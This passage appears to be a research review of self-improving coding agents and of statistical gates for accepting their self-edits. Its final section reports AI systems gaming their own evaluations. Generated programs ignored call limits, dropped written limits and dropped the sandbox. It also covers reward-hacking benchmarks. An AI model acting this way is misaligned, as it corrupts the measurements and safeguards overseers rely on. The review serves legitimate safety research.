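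### How well scores predict descendants

Wang and colleagues checked whether an agent's own score predicts how good its best descendant will be. For each method, they computed the correlation between the two across the finished tree of agents, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Method | Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
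| DGM | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | Pooled results of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the HGM's correlations are 0.51 and 0.87, still higher than the others'. To keep the comparison fair, the HGM's prediction leaves out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contains its best descendant.

The low correlations for SICA and the DGM are some evidence against choosing parents by score, but I would discount them a little. The starting agent is an ancestor of every other agent, so its best descendant is the best agent in the tree. It also tends to have one of the lowest scores, as do the best agent's other early ancestors. Any search that makes progress will therefore contain low scorers with excellent descendants, which lowers the correlation even if the highest-scoring agent at any given moment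 is also the best parent.

The three figures also come from three different trees, each grown by its own method. SICA's and the DGM's trees have at most about 13 fully tested agents, so a couple of agents could change the result. The finding by He that better agents don't make better edits is more direct evidence for Wang and colleagues' view, but it doesn't establish that some lineages are better at self-editing than others. Pooling relatives' test results could help for the simpler reason that relatives resemble each other, so a child's results are evidence about its parent, and a larger sample is less noisy.

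### The HGM's results

Wang and colleagues allowed each method 800 tests and started them all from the same agent. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 did the editing and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, did the editing and a small version solved the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
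| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The three methods' scores differ by only a few tasks. On SWE-bench, they solved 30, 32 and 34 of 60. The Polyglot percentages all match whole numbers of tasks out of 59 (12 for the starting agent, then 15, 16 and 18), which suggests a test set of about that size. A difference of two tasks is well within the noise, and the paper reports no repeat runs for these comparisons. The HGM came first on both benchmarks, which is mildly encouraging.

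The savings in computing time are much larger, but they probably have little to do with how the HGM picks parents. The DGM and the HGM ran the same number of tests on each benchmark, and SICA ran as many on Polyglot. The HGM keeps all its processors busy by editing some agents while it tests others, and the DGM could presumably adopt that schedule too. The experiments on all three methods cost about $5,000 in total.

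In the table's second comparison between greedy selection and the DGM's archive, the two were nearly level. SICA, which selects greedily, finished two tasks behind the DGM on SWE-bench and one behind on Polyglot. It came that close on SWE-bench even though its prompts grew too long for the model, causing errors that stopped its progress after 360 of the 800 tests, only enough to test six agents in full. SICA lets the editing agent read the whole history of earlier attempts, which the DGM doesn't, so the selection rule wasn't the only difference.

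The HGM's larger experiment is better evidence that it finds real improvements. With 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, after removing the 93 that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. The evolved agent solved 83 of the remaining 207 tasks, and its ancestor solved 72. SWE-agent, a well-known agent designed by people, solved 82 with the same model.

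### Sharing discoveries between branches

An archive lets a search follow many branches, but a good tool discovered on one branch doesn't reach the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by evolving agents in groups. Its system, GEA, picks two parents per round, pools their records (code changes, a failed task, logs and test results), and lets each parent use the pool when it edits itself. Children enter the archive under the DGM's rule.

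GEA chooses parents by

$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks the agent solves. The novelty $\text{nov}(i)$ measures how much the list of tasks it solves differs from those of the four most similar agents in the archive. An agent that solves 50% of tasks with a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.15, and one that solves 40% with a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.16 and goes first. GEA always takes the top two, so its choice is greedy, but about a score that rewards being different.

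Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM, using the same models and the same number of new agents for both (60 on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot). GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the DGM scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 and each Polyglot run about $1,500.

On Polyglot, the figures match 53 and 41 tasks out of 60, a large gap even for single runs. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different numbers of tasks. The DGM's 56.7% matches 34 out of 60, but no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives GEA's 71.0%, which matches 355 out of 500, the size of the full benchmark. The rise from GEA's starting score of 20.0% also overstates what evolution achieved, because Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. They made the switch for both methods,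 so it doesn't favor either.

The paper's analysis of tools supports the idea of sharing. Of nine important tool changes that appeared during the runs, GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM's best agent had five. The DGM had also discovered the other four, but on branches that didn't lead to its best agent. A purely greedy search avoids this problem because everything it keeps is on one line, but it discards whatever it finds elsewhere. GEA changes both the choice of parents and the information they get, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes.

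### GEPA: a small greedy gate and a pool of specialists

*GEPA* (2025) describes a method for evolving prompts that combines a greedy check with an archive. The paper argues that always editing the best candidate often traps the search in a local optimum. Once one strategy is ahead, it becomes hard to beat, and the search uses the rest of its budget on that strategy without learning anything new.

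GEPA's pool therefore records which candidate does best on each task. Suppose that, of four validation tasks, prompt P solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt Q solves tasks 1 and 4, and prompt R solves only task 2. A search that always edits the best candidate would edit P every time. GEPA excludes R, because P solves everything R does, and picks between P and Q with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the best score, including ties. P has a three in five chance of being picked and Q has two in five. Q solves fewer tasks than P, but it stays eligible because it is the only prompt that solves task 4.

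*AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on the method, explains how a new candidate gets into the pool:

1. GEPA runs the chosen parent on a small batch of training tasks, and a language model reads the results and rewrites one part of the prompt.
2. The parent and the new candidate are compared on the same small batch.
3. If the candidate passes, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

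At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

The small batch saves money in the same way as the early stages of AlphaEvolve's cascade, and it has the same weakness. Version B, which is slightly worse than A overall, would pass only if the batch happened to contain tasks that suit it. A version that passes is then fairly likely to stay eligible, because it needs to lead on only one task. Noise can also keep a poor candidate eligible, since a single lucky success on a hard task can make it look like a specialist until another candidate solves that task.

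GEPA's selection also works for harnesses. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applies it to two coding agents, and the winning version of one included changes to both its instructions and how it runs shell commands. *Beneath the Surface* also warns that similar final gains can come from different processes, so a final score is weak evidence of which part of a method produced the gain.

In He's experiments with small open models, loops that revised the instructions eight times in a row reached about the same average accuracy on held-out questions as GEPA, which keeps a pool of candidates. But eight revisions give a pool little time to improve the results.

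### When an archive is worth its cost

A search space is deceptive if following the score leads away from the best solutions. There is some evidence that agent code is like this. The lineage of the DGM's best agent twice went through an agent that scored below its parent. ShinkaEvolve stalled on circle packing, where the score contains no noise, when it always edited the best program.

But deception probably matters less early in a run. If edits are about as likely to help as to hurt, as in He's simulation, a greedy search can expect an improvement every few rounds without going through a worse version. That changes once the obvious improvements have run out and nearly every edit to the best agent makes it worse. This fits ShinkaEvolve's pattern of a strong start followed by a stall.

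The budget determines whether a search gets that far. Suppose each edit to version B has a 10% chance of producing C. If the DGM picks B 62% of the time, it will need about 16 rounds on average to find C, which would cost $4,400 at the DGM's average of $275 per round on SWE-bench. SICA's whole run lasted 15 rounds. With a budget that small, greedy selection seems a sensible default, and the near tie between SICA and the DGM in Wang and colleagues' comparison also suggests this.

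Cheaper testing makes archives affordable again. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, a system built on the DGM's code. When SIFT creates a new agent, a language model compares its code with that of up to ten of the best agents so far, without seeing any test results. SIFT ranks the agents by the results of these comparisons and uses both the ranking and the benchmark scores to choose parents, so it can edit a promising agent before its tests finish. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, compared with about $6 to test an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks.

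SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 30 rounds, for about $150, and three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. All four runs beat the DGM's best agent, which got 30.7% after 80 rounds, although the comparison isn't exact because SIFT used a different model, GPT-5 mini, for the editing.

Noisy scores hurt a greedy search more than they hurt the DGM, which spreads its rounds over several parents. How much this matters depends on the size of the real differences. From the DGM's SWE-bench logs, He estimates that noise accounts for at most 3.3 points of the typical change in score and real effects for about 6.4, so most of a large measured gain is real. If real effects shrank to 2 points late in a run, noise would account for nearly three quarters of the variance.

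Even with an archive, the agent chosen at the end may have scored well by luck, and a longer search makes this more likely. Pooling results across related agents, as the HGM does, can help, but only if their tests are comparable. Fu and colleagues point out that the HGM tests agents on randomly drawn tasks, so an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues noticed that easy tasks also finish sooner, so many agents passed their first ten tests before their scores dropped quickly. This effect had mostly disappeared after 50 tests, but agents in their 800-test runs got about 15 tests each on average. SIFT avoids these problems by giving every agent it tests the same 50 tasks, which makes the comparisons fairer but leaves the winner fitted to those tasks.

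## Chance gains and statistical acceptance tests

A noisy score sometimes rises when nothing has improved, so a system that keeps every change that raises the score will accumulate changes that do nothing. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, and the proposer makes twenty edits in a row that have no effect. The following figures are approximate and treat each task as an independent coin flip.

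1. In one run the agent solves 30 tasks on average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{60 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 3.9$ tasks, or 6.5 percentage points.
2. If the system reruns both versions each time, they tie in about 7% of comparisons and the candidate wins half of the others. Greedy acceptance therefore keeps about 46% of the edits, or nine of the twenty.
3. If the system instead stores the best score so far and runs only the candidate, the first edit has to beat one earlier score, the second has to beat two, and the last has to beat twenty. The chances are roughly 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/21, which add up to 2.6 accepted edits. Because ties count as failures, the true figure is nearer 2.2.
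4. The stored score is now the best of 21 runs, which on average lies 1.9 standard deviations above the truth. The record reads about 62%, and the agent still solves 50%.

Real agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so their scores vary less than if each task were a coin flip. With the smaller noise assumed earlier, about 4.3 points on 60 tasks, the record would reach 58% instead of 62%. The system that reruns both versions would still keep about 45% of the edits, because a worthless edit wins nearly half its comparisons whether the noise is large or small.

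Edits that do some harm also get through. In the coin-flip model, an edit that lowers the agent's score by 2 points wins 38% of its comparisons against a rerun incumbent. Comparing edits with a stored record instead blocks more of the harmful ones, but it also blocks improvements. An edit that truly raises the score by 5 points beats a rerun incumbent about 68% of the time, and it beats a stored record of 37 tasks out of 60 only about 12% of the time.

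### Betting on each task

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares greedy acceptance to p-hacking, the practice of testing many hypotheses on one dataset and believing whichever looks significant. Its proposed replacement, also called PACE, runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores tasks where both get the same result. It counts a win for each task that only the candidate solves and a loss for each task that only the incumbent solves. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses.

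PACE then places an imaginary bet on each of these tasks. It starts with a wealth of $E = 1$ and updates it by

$$E \leftarrow E\,(1 + \lambda(2w - 1))$$

where $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\lambda$ is the share of its wealth that it stakes. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

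For a worthless candidate the game is fair at best, so a player who stops on reaching 20 still has an average wealth of at most 1. The player can therefore reach 20 at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, and it holds however often anyone checks the running total, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the developer keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

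Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, since $1.5^8$ is about 26. A single loss raises the requirement to ten wins. Wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ, so modest improvements are hard to detect. For example, an edit that raises the score by 5 points and changes the result on a fifth of 40 tasks would typically win five and lose three, leaving a wealth of 0.95. With only eight differing tasks, it would have to win all eight to be accepted, which has about a 2% chance of happening.

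### What PACE kept and rejected

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models solved grade-school math problems, and in each round a separate language model suggested one change to their system prompt. The acceptance rule used results on 40 problems to decide whether to keep each change, and ZayxShawn used 120 separate problems to check whether the accepted changes had really helped.

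In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it was the one large improvement available among many useless edits. Greedy acceptance made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the unseen problems. PACE made one change per run, which was always to remove the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points on the unseen problems. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much between the five runs that the difference may be noise. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

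A gain of 57 points is easy to detect, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did exactly as well as PACE. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from requiring evidence before accepting a change, rather than from PACE's betting method. With a milder handicap that lowered the score by 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the changes greedy acceptance kept were harmful.

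The other experiment offered no improvement to find. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so their scores moved at random.

| Model size (parameters) | Greedy: changes per run | Greedy: share with no real gain | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

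With the greedy rule, the agent rewrote its prompt repeatedly, but its score ended at or below where it started. Only the smallest model's score fell by clearly more than the variation between runs. The table covers three runs per model, all with one kind of self-modification. ZayxShawn argues that the method extends to code and tools based on its design, not on test results.

PACE's guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. If twenty worthless candidates each have up to a 5% chance of being accepted, PACE could accept one of them on average, and the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64% if the tests were independent. PACE also reuses the same 40 problems every round, so a proposer that learns from earlier results could tailor its edits to those problems. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't cover.

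### One error budget for a whole run

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine, or SGM, deals with both problems. It limits the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run, and it collects new evidence for every decision. Each decision goes through five steps:

1. The proposer suggests changes, and the system may screen them on development tasks in any way it likes.
2. The system picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
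3. It reserves part of the error budget for this test before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on newly drawn tasks and replaces the incumbent only if the test passes at the reserved level.
5. It records that part of the budget as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test crashed.

"Newly drawn" tasks can be random draws from a fixed pool, including tasks that came up before. The guarantee then covers performance only on that pool. The candidate must also have no access to the code that runs the tests and does the statistical accounting.

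The error budget $\delta$ is the total probability of a false acceptance that the developer will tolerate. A schedule that works for a run of any length gives test number $k$ the level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the level is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The levels $\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$ never add up to more than $\delta$, because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, so the second fraction in each term cancels the first fraction in the next.

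Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of even one false acceptance is then at most $\delta$. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate in test $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the system accepts it. A valid test accepts a worthless candidate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened earlier in the run, so $P(H_k \cap A_k) \le \alpha_k$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, which gives

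$$P\Big(\bigcup_k (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \le \sum_k P(H_k \cap A_k) \le \sum_k \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta$$

The tests don't have to be independent, so the proposer can use everything it learned from earlier rounds. The theorem also implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the incumbent's true score never falls during the run, as long as the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same. Neither result guarantees that the system will accept any proposal, since a rule that rejects every proposal also satisfies the theorem.

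### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a program that estimates areas under 36 curves. Each proposal changes how finely the program divides a curve, and the score is the share of areas it gets right within a tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Because the program's true score at every setting is known, they could identify every false acceptance.

With a tolerance of 0.001, a rule that accepted any candidate that looked better on eight sampled curves made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. SGM made none and reached a slightly higher final score (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used about nine times as many evaluations. A rule that tested every candidate at a fixed 5% level, with no error budget for the whole run, also made no false acceptances, and it scored slightly higher than SGM with slightly fewer evaluations. With a tolerance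 of 0.0001, even the eight-curve rule made no false acceptances. All three rules reached the same score, but SGM used more than three times as many evaluations as the eight-curve rule.

A second simulation, with randomly generated good, useless and harmful changes, did show a difference. The flat 5% test accepted a useless or harmful change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and SGM did so in 0.15% to 0.2%. But SGM also missed more improvements. When the larger improvements were only 0.10 on the simulation's scale, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the flat test. Nearly all of the errors that SGM avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect, which do little damage beyond adding clutter.

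The most realistic test had only two rounds. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, and the proposed change in each round was to continue training at a lower learning rate. The first candidate beat the incumbent by 11.9 points on 25,000 newly drawn images, and SGM installed it. The second was 0.43 points ahead on the development images, so a greedy rule would have kept it. But on another 25,000 newly drawn images, it was right on 401 that the incumbent got wrong, and the incumbent was right on 405 that it got wrong, so SGM rejected it. A later check on 12,804 untouched images put the rejected version 0.04 points ahead, so rejecting it lost almost no accuracy.

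### How many tasks a small gain takes

Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tasks that is always enough for a basic version of the test. For a true gain of $\mu$, a level of $\alpha_k$ and a chance $\beta$ of missing the improvement, it is

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2$$

The table uses $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so each test has an 80% chance of accepting a real improvement of the stated size.

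| Test number | Level $\alpha_k$ | Paired tasks for a 5-point gain | Paired tasks for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 9,600 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 | 3,300 |
| 80 | 0.0008% | 17,700 | 4,400 |

The DGM scored each working agent on 60 to 200 tasks. The significance level falls by a factor of more than 3,000 between the first test and the eightieth, but the number of tasks needed only about doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the level. Halving the size of the gain to be detected quadruples the number of tasks. Most of the testing is therefore needed to detect small improvements, and limiting chance acceptances over the whole run adds comparatively little.

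These task counts are sufficient but may be higher than necessary. The formula assumes the largest possible variation between the two versions, so a developer who knows the variation is smaller can use fewer tasks. In the DGM's logs, a typical edit changed the result on about 13 of 58 tasks. If that holds, the usual normal approximation for paired data gives about 700 tasks for a 5-point gain at the first test and 1,500 at the tenth. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. At the DGM's average of roughly $6 per task, running both versions on 700 tasks would cost over $8,000, compared with $22,000 for its entire 80-round run. A single test with 8,100 tasks would cost more than four such runs.

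By the same approximation, the smallest gain the DGM could have confirmed at the first test with its own samples is about 16 points for 60 tasks and 9 points for 200. Real effects in the logs had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so only about one edit in a hundred would have had a large enough gain to confirm with 60 tasks.

A better test would still miss some real improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, the candidate wins 55% of tasks and loses 45%, and the system may use up to 512 tasks. At the tenth test, SGM's method accepts this candidate 4.6% of the time, and no method with the same limit on the chance of a false acceptance could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

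### Limiting the share of bad changes

A developer may be able to allow some false acceptances. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST that limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. If a run accepts ten updates and one is that bad, the share for that run is 10%.

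TRUST also uses a betting test, with three changes:

- An update counts as bad only if it loses at least $\varepsilon$, which Gao and colleagues set to 10 points. An edit that changes nothing therefore isn't an error, and its wealth can grow.
- The test becomes stricter for tasks that earlier rounds have already used, to make up for possible tailoring.
- A language model reads the history and the proposed change, and moves more of the error budget to promising candidates. It does this before the test begins, so its mistakes can waste budget but can't break the guarantee.

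TRUST also raises the level of its tests as it accepts more updates, whereas SGM's levels only fall. With a budget of 30%, a run of 30 rounds and no adjustment by the language model, the first test has a level of 1%. The level rises to 2% after one acceptance and 5% after four, up to a fixed maximum. TRUST can use higher levels as good updates accumulate because each bad update then adds less to the share of bad updates in the run.

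Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. Each combination had five runs of 30 rounds, with at most 200 validation tasks. Final scores came from a separate set of 300 tasks. The table averages results across their six published settings and counts an accepted update as false if it brought no improvement.

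| Gate | Final gain (points) | False share of accepted updates | Share of real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |

The greedy gate's mistakes lowered its final score surprisingly little. It finished about a point behind TRUST on average and beat it in two of the six settings, although nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements. It also accepted half of the real improvements, which made up for much of the damage. On average, its score dropped about 5 points at some stage of a run, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. These drops matter little if the developer uses only the final version, but they matter more if each accepted version goes straight to users.

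The SGM gates did almost nothing in 30 rounds, probably because the test was too strict for so few tasks. At a significance level of 2.5%, a Hoeffding test on 200 tasks accepts a change only if its measured gain exceeds 19 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' experiments mostly use a betting test, which needs less evidence, so these results are a harsh test of SGM's general design, but they do show how it performs with a small set of tasks.

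TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured performance. It allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit how many lose slightly less. Five accepted updates that each lose 9 points would leave the agent 45 points worse, and none would count as an error. Researchers who study the approval of medical software call this gradual decline bio-creep, and Wu and colleagues give it as a reason to test for strict improvement. The guarantee also assumes that the correction for reused tasks is large enough, but Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to calculate the right size from data.

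### Abstaining when the evidence is thin

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds SGM's idea into a larger design called SEA. A frozen model sits inside a harness that the system may edit, and every edit needs a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used. The rule for harness edits adds a correction that SGM lacks. Installing an edit can change the situations the agent gets into, so evidence from before the edit may not apply afterwards. SEA therefore lowers its estimate of the gain:

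$$\text{LCB} = \text{CS}_{\delta_k}^{\text{lower}}(R_{\text{cand}} - R_{\text{base}}) - \varepsilon \cdot W_1(R_{\text{cand}}, R_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is a lower confidence limit on how much more reward the candidate earns than the current version on the same tasks. $W_1$ measures how far apart the two sets of rewards are, and $\varepsilon$ is an assumed sensitivity to the change (not TRUST's tolerance). SEA accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and keeps the current harness, possibly forever. Sengupta acknowledges not having proved that the run-wide guarantee holds when the system generates its own proposals and changes its own test conditions.

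On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. These are single runs, so gains of four or five tasks could be partly luck. The runs also don't test the rule for harness edits, because Sengupta left it out of the live experiments to save time. The gains came from other parts of the system, such as having the model write its own tests for each bug.

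If a rejected harness produces a good solution to a task, SEA keeps the solution and may try the harness again in a later round. SEA therefore uses a much looser rule for saving results than the strict test it uses to choose which harness runs.

### Limiting how far the agent can grow

New tasks take a lot of resources to create, but a system that reuses old ones may learn to pass them without getting better. For example, an agent might add a special case to its code for each validation task it fails. Each addition raises the validation score and so looks like an improvement, but the agent does no better on new tasks.

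Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose accepting an edit only if it meets two conditions. It must reduce the error rate on validation tasks by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, and the new version must stay within a family of programs whose capacity is at most $K$. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that members of the family can label in every possible way. A family whose programs can add special cases without limit has no finite capacity, so the cap eventually blocks further additions, even if the next one would raise the score.

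The margin comes from the most that a validation score could mislead for any program in the family:

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}$$

where $n_V$ is the number of validation tasks and $\delta_V$ the accepted chance of error. The formula leaves out a constant factor. The old and new versions' error rates can each be off by $\varepsilon_V$, so an edit that clears twice that amount plus $\tau$ must have reduced the true error by at least $\tau$. Since the bound holds for every program in the family at once, the system can reuse the same validation tasks for as many edits as it likes. The developer only has to fix the family, the cap and the margins before looking at the tasks. The number of accepted edits is also limited. If the error rate starts at 50% and $\tau$ is one point, there can be at most 50.

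This test requires a very large validation set or a very small family of programs. With a capacity of 100, 10,000 tasks and the missing constant set to 1, an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 points to be accepted. A family of $N$ programs has a capacity of at most $\log_2 N$, so the safe value for the 1,000-character programs in the earlier Self-Taught Optimizer example is about 6,600. Getting $\varepsilon_V$ down to 10 points would then take over 600,000 tasks, about as many as that system's own guarantee requires, and for the same reason.

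Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that some limit of this kind is necessary for learning to work on every possible distribution of tasks. They note that large fixed models often generalize far better than worst-case theory predicts, and they leave open the problem of finding a practical measure of capacity that still works when an agent changes several parts of itself. A developer could use a crude substitute today, such as limiting the length of the harness or banning code that mentions particular tasks, but the proof would not cover it.

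### Whether an archive needs these tests

A stricter test reduces false acceptances but rejects more real improvements. Reducing both errors requires more evidence. How strict the test should be depends on which error does more harm. ZayxShawn advises against a gate like PACE when the expected gains are tiny and missing a real improvement would be worse than keeping a useless change.

Wrongly admitting a version to an archive wastes little more than a few rounds, so a strict test would take a lot of computation to prevent a small loss. It would also defeat the archive's purpose, because any test for improvement would reject version B from the invented example, and the search would never reach version C. If B really is slightly worse, more data would only make the rejection more certain. A test with TRUST's tolerance might admit B, but an archive that stores every version that runs would admit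 it without a test.

Testing at promotion is much cheaper because the developer compares one version, instead of dozens, with the version it would replace. The test also measures the combined gain from all the edits between the two versions. The DGM's best agent scored 30 points above its starting agent. By Wu and colleagues' bound, a test at the full 5% level has an 80% chance of confirming a true gain that large with 200 paired tasks. The DGM's search seems to have used 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the remaining 300 would have been enough for this test. Running both agents on 200 of them would have cost about $2,300 at the average price per task, or a tenth of what the search cost.

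The developer has to pick the winner before using the reserved tasks. If the winner fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same tasks, they are searching again, and each further attempt needs its own share of the error budget and a test that remains valid when tasks are reused.

A promotion test measures only the combined effect of all the edits in a new version. A winning version may include several edits that do nothing and one or two that hurt, because a large overall gain can hide them. For example, in the harness that Lin and colleagues evolved, the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points when they tested it alone. Finding such edits means measuring effects of a few points, which takes hundreds or thousands of tasks. A test on scores also can't detect the loss of a safeguard that the score doesn't measure.

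There is more reason to test every edit when the system has no archive and each accepted version becomes the live agent, because a false acceptance reaches users at once. Strict tests on a small validation set are likely to stall such a system, as happened with the SGM gates in Gao and colleagues' comparison. A developer who can't add more tasks could let edits accumulate in a copy that nobody depends on, then test it against the live agent once the expected gain is large enough for the available tasks to detect.

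## When the agent can influence its own test

Statistical tests protect against luck, but not against a score that is wrong in the same direction every time. If a change makes the evaluator give 90% to an agent that solves 50% of its tasks, a second run will produce 90% again, and even a strict test will accept the change. Researchers call it evaluator gaming or reward hacking when the score rises but the agent gets no better at what the score was meant to measure.

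A change can raise the score by improving the agent or by making the measurement worse, and an acceptance rule based only on scores can't distinguish the two. Corrupting the measurement is often easier, because real improvements to a good agent get smaller as a run goes on, while a corrupted score can reach the maximum in one step. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A few proposed changes happen to weaken the measurement, and the rule keeps them because they score well.

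### Corrupted scores in the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) produced early examples of programs influencing their own test. Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. At first, most generated programs kept to the limits even when nothing enforced them. Programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so STOP rated them as better improvers. Their results may well have been better, since more attempts usually help, but the score didn't account for the extra calls.

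Rewritten improvers also often dropped the written limits, supposedly for "simplification". Zelikman and colleagues therefore moved the limits out of the improver's prompt, which STOP could rewrite, and into the description of the score, which it couldn't. But they note that the model may give less attention to limits that are no longer in the code it is editing.

Another case came from a bug in the scoring code for the parity puzzle. When some programs returned their predictions in an unexpected format, the code miscounted the matches instead of stopping with an error, and reported an "accuracy" of over 1000%. No correctly scored program could beat that. A check that rejects anything above 100% would catch this error but would miss a bug that turned 60% into 95%.

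### How often models propose such changes

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model tries to remove a safeguard. They ran generated code in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. They asked each of two models for 10,000 rewrites of the starting improver, then searched the text of each rewrite for signs that it would run code outside the sandbox.

| Model | Rewrites that dropped the sandbox | With a written warning |
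|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference. Comments in the code that mentioned the sandbox gave reasons such as efficiency, and Zelikman and colleagues found no explicitly malicious plans. The rates are for single proposals, before any selection. At GPT-4's rate, a run of 500 proposals would contain about two programs that dropped the sandbox, on average. Whether those programs were kept would depend on whether doing so raised the score.

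These models date from 2023. More recent studies report much higher figures, but they use broader definitions, so the increase doesn't show that the rate has risen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimize code against an easily computed measure of success. In 73.8% of the optimizations of GPU programs and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm-design problems, that measure improved but performance on the real task did not. This definition counts ordinary overfitting as well as tricks.

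*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to detect reward hacking, compares coding models released over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less often. The paper cautions that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

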